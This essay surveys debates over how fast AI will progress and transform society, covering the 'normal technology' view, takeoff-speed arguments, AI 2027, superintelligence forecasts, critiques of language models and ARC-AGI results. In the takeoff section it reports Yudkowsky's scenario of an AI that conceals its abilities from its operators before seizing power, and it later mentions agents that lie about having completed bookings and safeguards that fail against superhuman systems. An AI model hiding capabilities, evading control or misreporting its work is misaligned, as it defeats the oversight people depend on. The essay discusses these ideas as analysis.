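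The gains came when owners redesigned the factory. With a small motor on each machine, they could arrange machines along a production line in the order of the work. This required different buildings and new ways of controlling the process. Workers had more autonomy, so firms also had to hire and train them differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so industries found it by experiment.

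A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every procedure the same is roughly like the owner with one big motor. The comparison is good evidence that a general-purpose technology can be widely available long before it raises productivity, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. An owner who had just paid for a steam-powered building had a reason to wait until it wore out, whereas a firm can try AI for the price of a subscription. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite computers and the internet, which in their later years were cheaper to install than a new factory and still took decades to spread through the economy.

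### The ladder of generality

The slow stages come after a method is developed, but Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how methods improve. They picture a ladder on which each rung rests on the ones below. Each step up reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task, and increases the range of tasks that a given amount of effort can cover. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task, but machine learning lets them collect examples and have the computer find the pattern. Language models are higher up the ladder, because a written request is often enough. For instance, they have made it fairly trivial to build a translation program.

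Narayanan and Kapoor think the steps now proposed as the last before AGI, such as AI agents or a way to learn from few examples, may each turn out to be several steps. In-context learning already needs only a few examples, but it works for a limited set of tasks. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, felt similarly close to the goal with programmable computers and hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months, but more steps remained.

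On this view, GPT-4 belonged to a new rung, and people could immediately use it productively for tasks where errors did little harm and were easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, have lost many jobs. But despite GPT-4's breadth, people still had to build and test applications for tasks where errors were more harmful or harder to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor would learn little from its bar exam result even without Martínez's correction, because the exam rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, while much of a lawyer's work involves judgement that is hard to score.

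Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that any later model will cross a decisive threshold. Their *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and had immediate consequences. If a company announced AGI, people would still disagree about whether the system qualified, and its effects would be delayed while other firms worked out how to use it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also expected recognition to come decades later, but they thought the decisive change had already happened inside the models. For Narayanan and Kapoor, whether a system is transformative depends partly on what people later do with it, so nobody can settle the question on release day.

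A sudden jump in what models can do would not refute this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sudden improvements in methods are "certainly possible". When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in their essay rose, but they objected that one weak release was no reason to agree with them, just as a breakthrough would be no reason to disagree. In May 2026, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for withholding the prompt, code and logs, but accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can do certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

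### Reliability and power

A model can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent books a trip in 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it books the whole trip correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, so almost one booking in five is still faulty. One good demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a firm can sell the product. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major obstacle to useful agents.

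They also distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves specified tasks. Power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. An AI might know enough to design a drug trial, but it can't run one unless people let it experiment on patients. They argue that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two because it includes both proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials over the internet, which requires permission that people can withhold.

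They prefer "power" to "intelligence" because humans have become far more powerful with little change in their biology. Modern people can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their ancestors, and they see AI as another such tool. They say AI should therefore be compared with people who are using AI. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where a person adds almost nothing to a program. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, especially if the trained people work in teams with simple automated tools.

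In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project disputes this. The group, which includes Scott Alexander, wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon far surpasses people. It sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should lie at the human level. In 1980 someone might have called professional pundits the best possible forecasters, but Philip Tetlock's research later identified much better ones, and teams with statistical tools improved on those. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a fixed biological limit. They accept that people's forecasts can keep improving as their tools do, but argue that massive computing power gives less of an advantage in forecasting than in chess.

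That clarification is reasonable, but it makes the rule about simple tools essential. If the human team can use the best available AI, a tie may only mean that the team copied the AI's forecast.

### Whether AI is too unlike electricity

The AI Futures Project's main objection to the history is that a language model fits into existing work far more easily than a dynamo or a sepsis predictor. A hospital that wanted a tool like Epic's had to hold meetings, pay for it, connect it to its records and train the staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT. Alexander, a doctor, says he and a growing number of his colleagues do this, and he and his co-authors cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. People can consult the model much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, because it is general and takes requests in ordinary language.

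The AI Futures Project also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, and that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Grok's owners briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is not diffusion. Knowing that people have access to a system is of little use until we know how often they use it and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much the result depends on the question asked, and neither figure measures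 how often the advice changed a patient's treatment.

They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it has also made AI feel much faster than it is. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to learn about it while computers and connections became cheaper. People now must decide whether to use each new AI feature as soon as they hear about it.

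The objection holds for individual use, which doesn't require a new building or a committee's approval. It is less convincing about the kind of reorganisation that made electricity productive, because a doctor who privately consults a chatbot hasn't changed how the hospital runs.

Unlike a dynamo, which could not help an owner redesign the factory, a capable enough AI might plan the new workflow, write the software and prepare the applications to regulators. The AI Futures Project expects AI to provide this kind of help, and expects superintelligent systems to persuade governments to cut red tape. It also doubts that learning from real use must stay slow. A teenager can become a passable driver after ten or twenty hours of practice, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades because current systems learn inefficiently. The delay would be shorter for later systems if they needed much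 less data.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design doesn't remove them. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century because there isn't the agreement or political will to modernise it, although the drawbacks of not doing so are obvious. In law, if AI helps both sides in a dispute write more, competition can absorb the gains and the client's bill need not fall. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their work, includes two 2026 essays whose titles extend this argument to particular professions, "AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper" and "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

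The point about learner drivers weakens the essay's use of self-driving cars, since better learning methods could greatly shorten that kind of delay. Those methods wouldn't help much where the delay comes from having to wait for results or get permission. Doctors testing a drug for long-term side effects would still have to wait to see whether any appear, however much an AI learns from each patient.

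So far the economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In a 2026 essay, Derek Thompson noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, who had seemed vulnerable to automation. This evidence counts against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but it can't show that the effects will take decades, because the first years of a much faster change could look the same.

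Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a schedule, which makes their view harder to test. They said in 2025 that 2027 would look much like 2025, but they won't describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet. The AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get them to give a probability and a date for transformative AI.

Others object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to become able to replace people in much of what they do, gradually over several decades. When machines took over muscle work, people could turn to brain work, and the post asks what they would turn to if AI took over that too. oliviahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the 2035 job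 market, but that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted the complaint. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but wouldn't have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

### Where diffusion offers no protection

Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about danger. In their reply in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which limits how far slow diffusion can reassure anyone. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers needs neither the hospital's approval nor a redesigned workplace. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for calm about misuse therefore depends on society strengthening its defences quickly enough. They favour stronger defences over "extraordinary"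 government action, such as emergency restrictions on what companies may release, partly because they expect rivals to match the most advanced models within months.

The usual delays are also weak in AI laboratories. These laboratories face little regulation, their staff are expert users, and they can try a new model on their own work before anyone else has it. The AI Futures Project thinks this is enough for its scenario, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. The rest of the economy could remain as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor say until very capable systems emerged. In its reply, the project says the growth would be continuous but steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

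Narayanan and Kapoor give two answers. The first is that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including computing power, money, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' tendency to follow fashionable ideas. They note that developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expect that reliance to grow gradually. An August 2026 essay on their list is titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", though according to its subtitle the evidence is early and based on two case studies. The second answer is that even a vastly better model would not transform the economy until people had built products with it and changed institutions, which is slow work.

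The second answer assumes that people keep control over what the better model may do, but in a laboratory the people who grant those permissions also have the most to gain from doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong here. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they wrote that self-improving AI might be possible and might cause some sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow, and they called for early warning systems to detect it. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems do learn to improve themselves.

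## The view that progress is continuous but fast

People who hold the continuous-and-fast view expect AI systems to learn to improve themselves. They expect each model to follow from the one before it without a sharp break, but they think AI's effects will come within years and be far larger than those of electricity or the internet.

### Altman's account of GPT-4

In March 2023 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people would look back on GPT-4 as "a very early AI". According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he called it slow, buggy and bad at many things. He said the first computers had the same flaws but still pointed towards something important, which took a few decades to develop. He also described what OpenAI had made as a "larval proto-AGI".

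Fridman asked which version of GPT would stand out in a history of AI. Altman found it hard to name a moment when AI had arrived, because he saw progress as a "continual exponential". If he had to choose, he would pick ChatGPT because RLHF and the chat interface had made the technology easy to use, which changed its impact more than its capability.

A year later Altman told Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to be. Chris Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*, reported that Altman expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Altman thought people would soon look back on GPT-4 the way they then looked back on GPT-3.

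Both the praise and the disparagement of AI models are consistent with an exponential curve of progress. Suppose we could measure ability and found that it doubled every year. Any model would then have an eighth of the ability of one released three years later. No point on the curve would be special, because every model would look impressive next to earlier ones and weak next to later ones.

Altman also has a commercial interest in this view. OpenAI sells the current model and raises money to build the next one, so it gains when customers and investors expect steep improvement. His forecast about GPT-5 could be checked, and the results were mixed. The model disappointed many people, although Hendrycks and colleagues gave it about twice GPT-4's score.

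His later claims are harder to check. In 2025 he published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", and in August 2026 The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that he now believed the singularity had been reached. The magazine defines the singularity as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Elon Musk had made the same claim a few weeks earlier, while in May Hassabis had spoken only of the "foothills of the singularity".

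Marcus replied that none of these executives had defined the term, and that people could still turn the systems off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it might be impossible to know when we had crossed such a line, just as someone falling into a black hole notices nothing when escape becomes impossible. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current AI but said it still can't learn continually, so working with it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

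If Bostrom is right that nobody would notice the crossing, Altman's new claim could be true even though life feels much the same. But the claim is odd because in 2023 he described progress as a smooth exponential, which has no point at which the singularity could begin. He needs either a definition of the singularity that identifies such a point or evidence that growth is now faster than exponential.

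### How fast a "slow takeoff" is

The theory behind this view is older than GPT-4. Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for a slow takeoff. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and over eight years before it first doubled in two.

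We can turn these doubling times into growth rates. If output doubles in T years at a steady rate g, then

(1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022). The world economy has never sustained growth of 9% a year, let alone 19%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history. It is slow only compared with a fast takeoff, in which, he wrote, growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. At 3,000%, output doubles in less than eleven weeks.

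His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. A slightly worse version of something so powerful would still be worth a great deal, so people would use it and output would rise. He also argues from the way people develop technology. Developers try to make their products useful, and if a simple change would make an AI ten times more useful, somebody will probably have made it already. Large unexploited gains should therefore be rare. Alexander adds that a graph of British output runs smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. (How often other technologies have jumped is a question for the discussion of sudden abilities below.)

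Whether takeoff is slow or fast affects how people should prepare. A slow takeoff would leave time to test AI systems somewhat below human level and to involve governments, but many companies and countries would be competing and nobody would control the outcome. In a fast one, researchers would have to solve the safety problems beforehand, without being able to experiment on similar systems, and whoever built the first such AI might control what happened next. Alexander reports that Christiano, who argued for the slow version, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

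### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a sudden takeoff since at least 2008, went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says he doesn't expect 3,000% growth either. He expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI abruptly kills everyone.

Yudkowsky accepts that someone will always be able to look back and find earlier systems that led up to the final one. He denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile that physicists assembled in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before it worked, the pile was almost able to sustain a chain reaction. Each atom that splits causes, on average, k others to split. A small change to the pile can raise k from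 0.99, at which the reaction dies away, to 1.01, at which the reaction grows and the pile is a working reactor.

Alexander gives several similar cases. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's AlphaGo contained little that was new in AI but was far ahead of the previous trend in Go programs. He also imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, though the rate of improvement is the same in both years.

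Yudkowsky also thinks the economy is a poor place to look for warnings. If an AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, little changes, because most of the delay comes from bureaucracy. If it can drive a car, governments still have to allow it on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point about delays and find it reassuring, but it alarms Yudkowsky because an AI trying to seize power would not wait for legal approval, and the years before it acted could look uneventful.

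An AI might also hide what it can do. Yudkowsky imagines one that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly more capable AI that could conceal everything would no longer have that reason to hold back, so its behaviour would change abruptly.

The two spent the most effort on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are structured much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built spacecraft. The lineages separated about seven million years ago, a short time compared with the 500 million years since complex animals became common. Alexander calculates that if AI's history followed the same proportions, about one year would separate a chimpanzee-level system from a human-level one. Since a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, this one-year transition would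 be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent tools, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, however, want their systems to be useful, so they are unlikely to leave such an obvious gap.

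Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows something about how intelligence works. Evolution changes a species through a limited number of genes, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities at once. He infers that some fairly small change to a mind must make it far more general, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change too. I find Christiano more convincing on how often this would happen, since many well-funded teams are searching for such changes and each can sell a partial success, but his answer doesn't rule out a change that nobody had noticed.

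They also disagree about self-improvement. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine minds that think a million times faster than ours and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He sees no reason why they should take as long as human engineers to design a better computer chip. Christiano accepts that self-improvement could lead to runaway growth, but he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

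GPT-4 fits Christiano's account reasonably well. It was a limited system that people used and paid for, as one would expect of an early point on a continuous curve. But it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had already said in 2021 that GPT-3 might look like a precursor in hindsight. AI revenue offers an earlier test than world output. If AI earns trillions of dollars a year and there has still been no sudden takeoff, the claim that AI matters little until the very end will be harder to defend. Someone who expects dangerous AI to be a different kind of system from today's language models can object that its arrival doesn't depend on how well these models sell.

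### AI 2027 and automated research

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, goes from agents that help with coding to AI systems that do all the research needed to build their successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, explained later that year in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate dramatically when AI fully automates AI research.

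The acceleration comes late because partial automation helps less than one might expect. When AI takes over one part of the research, the parts that people still do become the bottleneck. A standard formula from computing shows the effect. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people:

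| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If the share rises steadily, most of the gain comes from the last tenth of the work. Someone watching the laboratory at 50% would see a useful tool and might reasonably expect the remaining half to add about the same gain. The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains how the AI Futures Project can regard today's AI as fairly ordinary and still expect an explosion.

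The second part of the argument is that better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If growth speeds up enough as ability rises, each doubling can take half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 6, then 3, and the total time would approach 24 months without exceeding it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this hyperbolic growth. The curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which is where the mathematical idea of a singularity comes from. The curve has no jumps, but nearly all of the growth happens just before that date.

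Nothing real grows to infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect limits to flatten such a curve into an S-shape at some point. Even researchers who think at superhuman speed have to wait for experiments to finish and for better chips to be built. In the table above, such delays would keep the share of work that AI speeds up below 100%, and even 1% of slow work halves the final speed. The scenario therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of thinking and coding, an empirical question that comes up again in the discussion of AI's effect on its own development.

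*AI 2027* can also fail Christiano's test. He reasoned that slightly weaker AI would spread widely enough to double world output over four years. In *AI 2027*, the crucial weaker systems work inside an AI company, where the usual delays to adoption hardly apply. Ability could then rise continuously while output stayed close to its old trend, then broke away very quickly. On this point Kokotajlo and his colleagues are closer to Yudkowsky than their belief in continuous progress would suggest.

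### What the two camps agreed

The *Common Ground* essay came out of a July 2025 workshop attended by Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. The participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none, so Carlini brought the *AI 2027* team together with Narayanan and Kapoor to write down what they agreed on.

Most of it depends on "strong AGI", which they describe as "humans in the cloud": AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to be a normal technology before strong AGI. They think people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks, and industries will adopt it gradually as it becomes reliable enough. Kokotajlo and his colleagues add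 that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as it approaches strong AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in return that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all, and their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only by learning from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. Kokotajlo and his colleagues see current progress as a sign that strong AGI is coming, and think it is more likely than not to arrive within the decade.

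Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks. They also agreed that at the end of 2029 AI might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might get lost on the site and then lie about having made the booking. The camps differ on how long such faults will last. The *AI 2027* camp expects developers to fix them, probably within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

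One of the shared forecasts already looks too cautious. The Asterisk essay predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By November 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems had constructed a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Mathematics is probably the easiest field for AI to make discoveries in, because it requires no laboratory and a computer can check many proofs. These results are weaker evidence about biology or medicine, but they came more than two years before the date in the forecast.

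The camps also agree on policy. Both think that making AI behave as people intend is an unsolved problem, and neither would let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want AI companies to allow independent audits and report what their systems can do. They also want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in ability as AI improves AI, and think it would be especially dangerous if a company kept one secret. They still disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can provide much of the protection if AI doesn't fully share human goals, but *AI 2027* expects those safeguards to fail against increasingly superhuman systems.

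The two camps' expectations for the next few years overlap so much that ordinary economic news does little to decide between them. Both predicted slow adoption and modest effects on jobs in 2026. Writers from both camps said they were working together on measurements that could show which future is coming before it arrives.

### Against a single step change

Genewein and his colleagues at Google DeepMind looked beyond human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define AGI as a system that roughly matches a median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

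They argue that the common picture of AGI arriving and causing one great change "could be inaccurate". Current AI is superhuman at many things and poor at others, so the first system to reach the human median across most tasks would be far above it on some. Progress might also continue after that point. Society could therefore face a series of large changes as AI enables breakthroughs in different sciences and technologies.

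Their case for continued progress starts with computing power. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it has grown by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together these multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. If that rate lasted a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion.

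How fast ability grows depends on how much each increase in effective compute adds to it. If each equal step in ability required ten times as much effective compute, this growth would produce one step a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If ability rose in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell which of these relationships, or what in between, will hold.

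Large changes could come even if the best models stopped improving. On one conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only a few companies can now afford would become available to almost anyone. If individual systems stayed at human level, their owners could still run millions of copies and organise them into something like a corporation, though it is unclear how much more capable such a group would be than its members.

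The report gives similar attention to obstacles, including shortages of good training data, rising costs and deliberate slowdowns after accidents. Research may also become harder as the easier discoveries run out. Economists estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI could do the researchers' work, growth in effective compute would take little more than a year to supply 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. These artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

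The authors conclude, with low confidence, that AI will probably either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly through it to a weak form of ASI. They think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at human level. This assumes there is no intelligence explosion, which they can't rule out and which could make the transition rapid. They therefore reject the idea that everything must change at one moment, but they leave open how fast the changes will be.

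They also report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard method, in which developers train a large model and then stop changing its internal parameters, is not enough to reach AGI. Researchers are trying to add missing features, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Genewein and colleagues think such additions might let the current method develop smoothly into AGI, but they accept that some of its faults may require a different method.

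## The view that language models lack something essential

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether today's method can develop into AGI. People who hold the missing-ingredient view think it can't. The four best-known critics each name a different missing ingredient, so a result that refutes one may not count against the others.

### Four different gaps

LeCun thinks that language models learn from the wrong material. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, quotes his short version: "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." A small child learns by watching and handling things that unsupported objects fall, and that a toy behind a cushion still exists. LeCun calls this kind of knowledge a world model. It lets people imagine what an action will do before they take it, and he doubts that a system can get it from text, because people rarely write down what everyone can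 see. In talks he has estimated how much data a child takes in through the eyes by the age of four:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text in a large language model's training set, which one person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison is rough, because most of what a child sees changes little from one second to the next, and people born blind develop normal intelligence without seeing any of it. LeCun proposes a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict the outline of what will happen next, without trying to predict details such as the movement of every leaf.

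Marcus worries more about whether models learn general rules. In 1998 he described small neural networks that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. A person would notice that the output always equals the input and would copy an odd number correctly. The networks changed its last digit to 0, because they had learned the pattern in the examples but not the general rule. Marcus thinks today's models have the same weakness on a much larger scale. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, reported by R&D World, he said they still often fail on things unlike their training data. His examples included models that can't label the parts of an elephant, or that produce five hands when the user wants three.

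Marcus also doubts that more data and computing power will fix this. He argued that scaling laws describe a trend, like Moore's law for computer chips, and that the trend had begun to fade. As evidence, he said that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5 was "just okay". He thinks the mind has several parts that work differently, while a language model relies on one of them, so he favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with other methods. Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" many researchers read as an argument for scaling, has publicly praised Marcus's case against language models.

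François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argues that people confuse intelligence with skill. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" he pointed out that a developer can buy almost any skill with enough examples or enough hand-written rules. What matters to him is how little a system needs in order to pick up a new one. In simplified form, his measure for a single task is

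efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people learn a card game unlike any they know and reach the same standard, one after 5 rounds and the other after 500. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. GPT-4's exam results are weak evidence of intelligence by this measure, because its training data probably contained far more law and medicine than any candidate could read.

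Goertzel makes the broadest claim. His "core AGI hypothesis" of 2014 is that creating a system with broad scope and strong powers of generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating a narrower one. He classes GPT-4 and its contemporaries as narrow. A system confined to tasks illustrated on the internet, which he calls "closed-scope", can seem general because those tasks cover far more ground than any one person knows. Humanity is not confined in this way, since the internet now explains much that nobody knew how to do a century ago.

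Goertzel concluded that gradual improvement would not bring language models to human level with any realistic amount of computing power, though he thought they could become a significant part of a system that did reach it. He warned that developers might soon fix individual weaknesses on his list and asked readers to look at the overall pattern. The advice is sensible, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because he can count each new success as one more task inside the closed scope.

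All four critics expect a new method to come before human-level AI. GPT-4 used the same basic method as GPT-3, so people who hold this view deny that there was a jump in 2023 but still expect one later.

This view expects a jump in how the systems work, which need not coincide with a jump in performance. The first jet aeroplane, in 1939, was slower than the best propeller planes of the day, and jets only later reached speeds that propellers couldn't. Similarly, the missing ingredient might first appear in a system that does worse than Astra on most tests. It might also arrive unannounced, because developers keep changing how they build models. Since 2024 they have trained the leading models to reason at length before replying, using trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A critic can call this a new method even if an optimist considers it an improvement to the old one.

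### The ARC puzzles

The puzzles Chollet published with his 2019 paper later became the first of three versions of a benchmark called ARC-AGI. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the second grid for a new example. A rule might be, for instance, to fill every closed outline with yellow and leave open ones empty. Each task has a different rule, and the rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorised facts help little.

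Chollet reported that scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules harder to find, for instance by combining several rules in one task or making a rule depend on context. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts. Ordinary language models scored 0%, and the reasoning models of the time scored only a few per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% within a year.

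The third version replaced the grids with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says players get no instructions and must explore, learn what the controls do, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. About 500 members of the public tried the games beforehand, and people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it uses, because Chollet's theory is about how much experience a learner needs.

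| Version | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64–76% on average, depending on the set | GPT-4o: 5% | o3 (early version): 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average | GPT-4o: 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Can solve every game | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% |

The averages for the first version come from a 2024 study of ordinary adults by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University. People's results on the third version are not an average score, so they aren't directly comparable with the other two.

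### Astra's two scores

Astra has two results on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines what the model keeps from earlier turns in a game, which can take hundreds of turns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress the record of long games so that Astra could continue from it.

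| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the bottom row, Astra with reasoning switched off in OpenAI's harness still did far better than it did with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. The better runs also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

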